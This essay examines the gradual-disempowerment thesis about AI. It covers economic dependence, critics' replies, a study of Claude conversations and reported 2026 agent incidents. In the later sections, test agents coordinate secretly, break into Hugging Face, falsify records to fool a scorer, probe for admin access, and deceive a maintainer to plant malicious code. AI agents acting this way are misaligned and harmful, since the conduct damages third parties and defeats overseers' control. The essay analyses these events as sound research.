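Most of the argument rests on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that dependence on people does more to keep societies aligned than visible influences such as voting and shopping, and that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

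### Why firms and governments look after people

Suppose the twelve technicians from the hiring example ask for rotas that leave their weekends free, which would cost the firm £100,000 a year. The firm refuses and they go on strike. If each day without them costs £40,000 in lost production, by the third day the strike has cost the firm more than a year of better rotas would. If AI-run machines do nine-tenths of the technicians' work, each day costs only £4,000, and the firm can hold out for 25 days before its losses reach £100,000. The technicians still have the same right to strike, but using it puts much less pressure on the firm.

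Governments depend on people for taxes. Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from wages. Closing its technical colleges would save £5 billion a year, but a less skilled workforce would pay a tenth less tax on its wages, a loss of £8 billion, so the government keeps the colleges open. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and the government still collects £100 billion but only £20 billion of it from wages. Closing the colleges would still save £5 billion but would reduce tax revenue by only £2 billion. Ministers may keep them open out of decency or fear of the voters, but they no longer have a financial reason to.

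Kulveit and colleagues point to a partial precedent in "rentier states", which get more of their revenue from oil or similar sources than from taxes. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their governments can use the revenue to keep elites and the army loyal. Governments also depend on soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse to act against it. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, but a government with automated surveillance and weapons would need far fewer of these people.

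Dependence can't be the only reason governments look after people. They pay pensions to citizens whose labour they will never need again, and Norway is still a democracy even though it earns a great deal from oil. A defender of the thesis can answer that a government that wanted to ignore pensioners would still need officials, soldiers and taxpayers to go along with it. Norway also needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its example doesn't show how a state would behave if it needed neither.

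Earlier machines didn't remove this dependence, because they took over particular tasks and left people to do others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. AI could take over that judgement too, and workers who lost one task might then find no harder task to move to. Firms would also have reasons to switch besides the quality of the work. They can copy software, which they can't do with a trained technician, and they pay no social security contributions for it. Kulveit and colleagues add "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in human skills they expect AI to replace. If a college closes its course for technicians because it expects the job to be gone in five years, a firm that would have preferred people may have to automate because it can't find any.

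Culture has depended on people surviving to pass it on. A set of beliefs that ruined its holders usually died out with them, which limited the harm that beliefs could do. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea alive even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered other companies' training data. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1.

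Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever, living on investments or state payments, while AI systems make most of the decisions about what the economy produces. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. (Whether well-aligned AI systems would prevent either outcome is a separate dispute.)

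### Earlier versions of the argument

Several writers had already described a loss of control without a takeover. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins with the problem that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force that has to reduce reported crime can catch more burglars, or it can discourage people from reporting burglaries. Machine learning is good at finding any way to improve a measure, so institutions that rely on it get better at lowering reported crime but not necessarily at preventing burglary. People correct the worst measures for a while, but the system eventually becomes too complicated for them to correct. Christiano expects resistance, but he thinks that popular reform movements will mostly aim at the wrong things and that states that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. The second half of his essay is about AI systems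 that seek influence, which brings it closer to Carlsmith's argument.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares a robust agent-agnostic process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Critch then tells three stories about a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until people can no longer stop them. In the first, companies automate their managers before their engineers. In the second, they automate their engineers first, and in the third, banks automate rather than fall behind. Competition leads to human extinction in all three. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not be enough to prevent this outcome.

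Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised on the idea, writes as tkgilbert and explains it in terms of roles. To understand such a process, he suggests asking whether the market has monopolies, unions and effective regulation before asking what any one firm will do. This is very close to the structural claim that position explains power. Critch's stories show what he means by robustness, but they are weak evidence that the process is robust, because he wrote all three endings. Finding out whether competition is robust in this sense would require studying real markets.

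Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges the usual view of existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. She argues that harms usually classed as ethical or social risks, which look survivable individually, could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. In her scenario, the damage weakens institutions until a shock brings them down. By contrast, the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe may never collapse. An AI-run ministry might cut crime and collect taxes more efficiently than any before it while citizens lost their say in government.

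### Preferences, usefulness and the older structural theories

Kulveit and colleagues agree with the structural theories that no one holds power and that actors' positions explain what they do. A firm, for example, automates because its rivals have, whoever runs it. The theories' claim that power works through people's ordinary conduct fits only the early stages of disempowerment. Managers, ministers and shoppers start the process by choosing AI, but their choices matter less as it continues.

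A follower of Foucault would object to measuring the loss against what people want, because by that measure a recommender system that changes a viewer's taste and then satisfies it serves him well. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have made no sense to many past societies. They answer that one can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. But then somebody has to decide what welfare is, and Foucault's pastoral power works through people who claim to know what is good for others.

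The objection does little to weaken the absolute form of the thesis, because people who can't afford food have lost something, whatever shaped their preferences. It weakens the relative form more. Suppose a generation grows up with AI tutors and companions and is happy to leave politics to AI. Its members get what they want, so society is aligned with them by Kulveit and colleagues' definition, but they are also disempowered because they can't influence what happens. Calling this a loss requires a standard other than their preferences. Kulveit and colleagues suggest humanity's potential to direct resources towards ends that it chooses, but culture also shapes how much a society values such choice.

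The deeper difference is whether people are useful to the institutions that govern them. Governmentality steers people whose conduct matters to those who govern. A state that needs skilled workers and willing taxpayers builds schools and keeps statistics, and a lender rewards the applicant who learns to look like a good risk because it hopes to profit from her. Gradual disempowerment begins when institutions no longer have much use for what people do. Those institutions might still steer people, and Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that manages its citizens as threats or inconveniences. But keeping people out of the way is a much cruder aim than getting them to work, save and study, and it requires far less knowledge of them.

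Young's theory has the same problem, because it relies on people acting together. A boycott of a clothing company can succeed because the company needs its customers' money, and a strike can succeed because it needs its workers' labor. If the thesis is right, people could fully accept their shared responsibility and still find that acting together no longer changes much.

### What conversations with Claude show

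Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A user who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is a narcissist and accepts the answer counts as at risk, even if the answer is right.

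One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe risk, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

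Even at such low rates, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. But infrequent rating mistakes can skew rates this low. The stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be errors. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

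They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the rise was gradual, and a change in who gives ratings could have caused part of it. Suppose 5 of 100 rated conversations carry a risk and 50 are complaints about simple errors. If better models eliminate 40 of the complaints, the risky share rises from 5% to over 8% even though nobody has become more dependent. Conversations about personal matters also became more common, but this can't explain the whole increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

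The finding about approval is more relevant to competition. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowering potential, though less often where they later regretted an action. A company that trained its assistant only to win approval might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. They generated up to 32 answers to each and let a preference model, which scores answers during training, choose the best. The share of disempowering answers changed little, so the preference model did not strongly favor such answers, but it did not screen them out either.

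None of this measures influence over institutions, since someone can regret a message to an ex-partner without losing any control over the economy. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection through human–AI teams, which they expect people to face as competitors before autonomous agents. For example, a columnist might use an assistant to write five articles in the time a rival takes to write one. If she no longer notices when the assistant's opinions replace her own, newspapers will print more of the assistant's opinions and fewer of any person's, even though a person signs every article. This is plausible, but the study didn't follow users across conversations or into their work.

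### Jobs and the evidence for competition

The central premise is that institutions need people's labour less and less. Figures for how many firms use AI measure this only loosely, because a firm that uses it to write job advertisements counts as an adopter but may need its technicians as much as ever. Anthropic's figures on the spread of coding agents have the same limitation, since they show that programmers use agents but not whether employers need fewer programmers.

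Young people's employment is more informative, since employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone. Suppose it falls by 12% in occupations whose tasks AI can do and by 4% in others. AI might explain the eight-point gap, but so might overhiring in the affected industries during a boom, or a rise in interest rates that hit them harder. Comparing older workers in the same occupations would help, because a slump in an industry should affect both age groups, while AI that does junior work should mainly affect the young. Employers might also have cut training posts because they expected AI to improve. That would count as anticipatory disinvestment, so a gap that current AI didn't cause could still fit the thesis.

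Rising wages wouldn't refute the thesis either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages grow at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. We would therefore expect a healthy labour market for at least some years whether the thesis is true or false. Labour's share of national income would be a better test. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States for more than a century, despite all the automation in that time. If AI spread through most industries and the share stayed near 60% for a decade, their premise would look much weaker.

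The most direct evidence on the strength of competitive pressure is expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organizations carried on as usual. Only dangerous AI capabilities received as high an average severity rating. The experts put the probability below 10% if practical countermeasures were taken, which suggests that they don't regard competition as unstoppable.

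Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, which is a different process from many ordinary firms replacing their staff. Their definition of catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which is far short of permanent disempowerment. The category of inequality and unemployment may be closer to the thesis, and the experts put its probability above 10% even with countermeasures.

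### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accepts that AI could gradually disrupt many parts of society, but thinks that people would fight back. He criticizes Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for using only positive feedback, in which each change produces more of the same, and leaving out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that limits it. In his view, this makes their scenarios technologically deterministic, with society as a nearly passive recipient of the technology's effects.

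Jedlička expects conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of those who lose out will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier displaced workers were. What people believe will matter as much as what AI does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. If the public blames AI for redundancies that bad management caused, the anger will be just as real. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might even lead people to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a change of course that society makes because it expects a technological threshold, perhaps before anyone reaches it.

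His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when people destroyed threshing machines. These are good evidence that new machines provoke revolt, but mechanization continued despite the revolts. Jedlička himself says their direct effects were often short-lived. He also warns that an uprising can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it, and that a gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

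He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organized conflict and discuss revolution mainly to explain how a state equipped with AI could prevent it. But his charge that they use only positive feedback is too strong. *Gradual Disempowerment* refers throughout to strikes, elections, soldiers who refuse orders and the collapse of societies that fail their people, all of which are negative feedback. It argues that these checks exist now but will weaken. The disagreement is about whether people will use them in time.

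### The public response of 2026

People have responded in many ways. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and union action in the creative industries, including by the Writers Guild of America in 2023. In 2026, the response also included an employees' letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", pauses by AI companies, and new laws. These responses count against any version of the thesis in which people notice what is happening too late. Whether they also count against the mechanism depends on what each one slows down.

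An employees' letter has force because the employer needs the people who signed it. This is an example of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but AI companies are trying to automate their own work. If these companies came to need fewer researchers, a letter with the same signatures would worry them less.

A pause in training delays a company's next model and may prevent a serious accident. It also proves that competition doesn't force every company to keep training all the time. But customers can still replace staff with the models they already have. Rivals can also catch up during the pause, so unless they pause too, the company has to resume fairly soon or accept losing business.

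Laws could do more, depending on what they require. A rule that developers must test models for dangerous abilities would not stop a firm from automating its personnel department. Kulveit and colleagues discuss measures that would affect the process directly, such as compulsory human oversight of important decisions, limits on AI systems owning property, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect these to be stopgaps, since each reduces the profit from AI and so gives firms a reason to evade it. The union action that Jedlička cites comes closest to addressing the mechanism, because the writers bargained over the use of AI in their own jobs while the studios still needed writers.

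### When resistance weakens itself

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared about nineteen months before Jedlička's paper, but it contains an answer to him. Its fifth claim is that pressure in one part of society can weaken resistance in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Attempts to help can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people can buy food again, but they now depend on the government for their income. Because the government no longer depends on their taxes, they have less influence over it just when they need it more.

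A simple example shows why timing matters. Suppose people have 100 points of influence, and competition moves 4 points a year to AI. Through strikes, votes and laws, people win back 5% of whatever they still have. At 90 points they win back 4.5 a year and recover. At 80 they win back 4 and stay level, and at 60 they win back 3 and keep losing influence. If companies use their profits to weaken unions and the 5% becomes 4%, people can't recover from any loss at all. In this example, Jedlička's revolt succeeds if it starts early, but fails if the same people start it later with the same determination.

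The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The answer also has a gap. Kulveit and colleagues say that the links between the economy, culture and the state are neutral with regard to human values. If so, the links can spread resistance as easily as pressure. Popular anger can lead to a law that makes automation more expensive, and firms can then keep more of their staff, who have more bargaining power as a result. The links will mostly work against people only if competition has a stronger effect than public opposition, and the fact that the systems are connected doesn't show that it does.

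Competition between countries is probably the better argument for it. In one of Critch's stories, countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose importance as business moves elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues similarly fear that the states whose people have the least power could have the strongest economies. Jedlička expects different regions to take different paths, and thinks the European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social insurance, may absorb the loss of jobs better than the United States. How long it could keep doing so would depend on how much it had to trade with countries that had chosen differently, or defend itself against them.

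## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about who held the power

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Someone who explains outcomes by agents' goals will point to the hundreds of agents that knowingly went beyond their task. A structural theorist will point out that OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and a shared software service, and that nobody was watching them.

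Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's own inquiry. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning.

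### How the attack came about

In the ExploitGym test, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness offered no way in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

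On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents through a service they all used. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on this improvised message board. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 had taken part and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A second agent, with the same task but a much larger budget, took over the first one's notes and began handing out work. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. The agents developed rules for holding or vetoing one another's plans. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents.

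The attack grew out of one of these projects. On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, and early the next morning it found a way to read data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work to join the attack. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 already established on the board. They spread through Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. Early on 12 July many of them stopped running at the same moment, which METR could not explain, and the next day Hugging Face shut out the rest.

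### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers to their test and might not have considered this cheating. METR's findings complicate the first claim and contradict the second. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, while METR says this motive was often hard to separate from interest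 in the scorer.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the string, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had. Their behavior is hard to explain in purely structural terms, because the real incentives gave them no reason to attack anyone, and they acted on a mistaken belief about those incentives. A structural theorist can reply that OpenAI's instructions encouraged that belief by stating that any other approach would fail.

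METR also found that the agents often recognized in their reasoning that they were out of bounds, and it found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent accepted that it was outside the intended scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did, though a few refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it thought this would be manipulative.

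This is the evidence that Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o couldn't provide, because many of these agents recognized a moral constraint and then ignored it.

Their behaviour also fits the definition of power-seeking. OpenAI describes agents that stopped looking for what would help with their own task and instead collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect mainly agents with open-ended goals to seek extreme power, and passing one test is not such a goal. But these agents' task was impossible to finish, so in practice they had no natural stopping point.

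Carlsmith's account fits the agents' concealment less well. He expects a power-seeking agent to hide its actions from anyone who might revoke its permissions. The agents did put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their actions, but their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contain false entries, all of them small tests. The agents also reasoned frequently about getting past automated security checks, but METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people. That finding calls for some caution because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

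### Whose absence would have made a difference

By Dahl's subtraction, the agent that started the main board probably made little difference, since other agents had set up a smaller board five hours earlier without its knowledge, and OpenAI had wiped an older one only days before. A board would almost certainly have appeared whichever agent came first, which is what structural theorists mean when they say that power needs no holder. The agent that found the way into Hugging Face probably mattered more, since only about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved before its discovery.

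In the clearest case of one party having power over another, both parties were AI agents. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. The other posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first dropped its objection.

Dahl measures power by how much an actor's action changes the probability of an outcome. The agents taken together score close to one, because Hugging Face would almost certainly have kept control of its servers that weekend if the agents had not been running. The OpenAI researchers who launched them score close to one for the same reason. Dahl's measure gives a high score to everyone whose action was necessary, so it can't show whether the agents or OpenAI held the power.

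### Similar failures at different organizations

Anthropic has reported incidents too. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions them alongside OpenAI's as a sign that capable agents in internal research settings may act beyond their authorized scope. When models from rival companies fail in similar circumstances, those circumstances are an obvious possible cause.

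The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. But AISI, which has no models to sell, found similar behaviour in its own tests in July.

OpenAI has the best evidence that the circumstances mattered. Its test ran without cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), the usual system prompt, automated review of agents' actions, or monitoring of their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt.

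That is a very large effect, though the company that reported it has an interest in showing that its public products are safe. The agent is also still part of the explanation, because a system prompt is only text and works because the model responds to it.

The similarity between companies may also arise because they train their models in similar ways. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model, and that training then reinforced them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI didn't cover this, so OpenAI is the only source for its finding. People also hear about the tests that go wrong. Without knowing how many similar tests passed without incident, we can't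 say how strongly the conditions favoured a breach.

### Different models in the same test

In late July, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks, but AISI had given them live internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

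AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes the difference look larger than it was, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. It is better to count runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. If they had been independent, and Mythos 5 and Sol had been equally likely to go out of scope, there would be less than a 2% chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten out-of-scope runs. But in the extreme case, where a single agent drew in all the others, the comparison would be one run against one.

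AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, which made the challenge falsely appear impossible to solve within the rules. The comparison is fair only if both models received the faulty prompt about equally often. But the prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

In September AISI reported on a test of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, this time against simulated targets. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model acted outside the test's scope in a minority of cases, even when AISI had made the scope explicit. Some of these actions were simulated supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 had tried to plant such code in July.

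Explicit limits therefore don't always hold, but this finding alone doesn't show whether Astra is more likely than another model to break them.

A separate simulation did compare Astra with Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. The two models seem to have different weaknesses, so which one looks safer may depend on the setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

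Together, these tests make it likely that models differ in ways that affect what happens, which is hard to explain if agency is only a status that people confer. But Mythos 5 and Sol differed roughly sevenfold in AISI's July runs, while OpenAI reports that changing the set-up around a model made a difference of more than a hundredfold. The figures come from different tests, and OpenAI's describes how far the rate can fall rather than how far it usually falls. A comparably large gap between two models under identical production safeguards would be much stronger evidence for the agent-centred account.

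### Foresight and control

By Lazar's test, a system exercises power itself when its designers and deployers could not foresee and control what it decided.

| Case | What the operators could foresee | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July test | Unauthorized messages and internet use, which staff had seen in May | The test and its safeguards, though they connected their agents to the attack only on 20 July |
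| AISI's July test | Misuse of the internet, but less clearly the deception of real people | All the runs, which they ended within an hour of discovering the problem |
| AISI's September simulation | The kind of attack they were testing for | The whole environment |

OpenAI had plenty of warning. An agent left the first known message for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed one weakness and cleared the board, but the people leading the response didn't understand what the board was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day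 before the breach. Nobody could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't need to know the target to see that its controls kept failing.

Much of the power in this case therefore belonged to OpenAI, which could have prevented the attack by using safeguards it already had. But the agents made the decisions while nobody was watching. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

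AISI had less warning, but it did have some, since its agents' out-of-scope activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. AISI accepts that it didn't reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had not anticipated that an agent would use that access to deceive real people, so the deception is the strongest candidate for a case in which the agent held the power.

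The AISI incident is a weaker example of disobedience because the prompt didn't specify how the agents could use the internet, as OpenAI points out, although it did name the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior" and thinks the models found loopholes rather than breaking rules.

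The distinction matters because people can describe almost any bad result as unintended once it has happened. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that we should judge misalignment against a target fixed in advance. The Hugging Face attack meets that standard, since the instructions allowed only one route and the agents wrote that they had left it. AISI's July case meets it less clearly.

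So neither case fully supports the agent-centred account. The agents at OpenAI clearly went against their instructions, but the company had weeks of warning. Mythos 5 did something its testers hadn't expected, but its instructions were looser. In AISI's September simulation, the agent had an explicit scope and sometimes ignored it, but the testers were looking for that behaviour and had made sure it couldn't affect anyone.

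### Access to systems and power over people

In AISI's worst case, the agent needed a maintainer to approve its code, and the maintainer refused. The agent's power over other people would have worked through the maintainer's ordinary conduct, as structural theorists expect, so the refusal stopped it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval and got further, but they gained only access to computers and data.

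That access was brief. Hugging Face lost control of some of its systems for about two days, and AISI found no real-world harm from its own incident. OpenAI quarantined the internal model and paused some of its training. None of this resembles lasting disempowerment. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot, a judgement about what more capable agents might do later.

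The incidents also provide little evidence of how far these agents would have gone. METR's inquiry did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so it can't settle Thorstad's question of whether agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. An agent determined to keep its power would presumably have tried harder than these agents did when Hugging Face revoked their access. Some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, and one considered creating a new credential.

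The following week's events, which METR did not investigate, are more worrying. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Agents with such access might be able to interfere with the systems their owner would use to stop them. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs after a security alert on 19 July, so it is unknown whether these agents would have tried to interfere.

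## Whether disempowerment can follow when AI systems are aligned

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that they had gone beyond their task. Even if developers solved that problem and every AI system did what the people responsible for it wanted, Kulveit and colleagues think people could still lose their influence, because firms and states would no longer depend on them. If they are right, a structural theory could explain the loss even if no AI system pursued goals of its own.

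In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that disempowerment is unlikely if AI systems are aligned. He finds the idea of gradual disempowerment useful for thinking about two familiar dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power among a few people, but doubts that it is an important separate danger. He thinks the most convincing versions either rely on misalignment or leave some people in charge. He calls the essay very rough, but it drew detailed replies from Kulveit and his co-author David Krueger. A third co-author, the University of Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud, has had a similar argument with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

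### What owners could still do

People could lose their wages and still have an income. If machines do all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and Davidson expects those owners to be people. Their AI systems could invest for them as skilfully as anyone else's. AI systems might earn wages too, but he expects competition to push those wages down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, since companies can quickly produce more of it. A system that spends all its income on running costs can't save, so it can't outbid people for anything. If AI systems earned more than their running costs, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

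The argument about wages is the weakest of these. One reply to Davidson is that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, because competition would push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend and reinvest the difference. Davidson accepts that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the AIs' costs, but his argument about ownership and taxes doesn't depend on that.

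Davidson thinks wealth would also protect people's influence over culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would decide what sells. Some would fall for addictive products, but they would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who did well. As for politics, he asks how the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if each could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser where their decisions were leading. They would have strong reasons to cooperate, and only a few people would need to coordinate.

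All this protects owners and officials much better than it protects anyone else. Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they didn't need. He finds the thesis most plausible in a version where markets, competition and cultural change disempower most people, while a small elite keeps its capital and its control of AI. The result would resemble that of a coup, although nobody would have to seize power. This explanation is still largely structural, even though it leaves some people with a great deal of power.

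Davidson thinks everyone could lose power even if developers solved alignment, but he guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The risk can still be worth worrying about: if those dangers were 20% likely, this one would be 2% likely by his estimate. Krueger similarly replied that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup, and Davidson qualified his summary in response.

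He also thinks most work on the problem can wait, because people will understand a gradual process better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. Waiting is risky if, as Kulveit and colleagues predict, people's power to respond shrinks in the meantime.

### What "aligned" means in this dispute

Some of the disagreement is about a word. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit says that gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on misalignment if "aligned" has a fairly common meaning, which is that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He agrees that it does depend on misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. People in this debate use the word in at least four senses:

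| Aligned with | What the system does | Could everyone still lose power? |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | What the developer wants and approves | Kulveit thinks so; Davidson doubts it |
| One person | Advances that person's interests | Duvenaud thinks so, but isn't certain; Greenblatt doubts it |
| An institution | Advances the aims of a company or state | Kulveit thinks so; Greenblatt agrees it would be dangerous but expects people to prevent it |
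| Humanity | What humanity would want on reflection | Kulveit thinks not |

Suppose developers know how to build an AI system that serves people faithfully, but it costs a fifth more to run than one that serves them less well. Competition then leads most firms to buy the cheaper system. Krueger thinks something like this is likely, and describes it as misalignment that happens despite a solution to alignment. Davidson finds this argument convincing, but would rather call it competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI. They expect the same events for the same reasons, so here they disagree only about what to call them.

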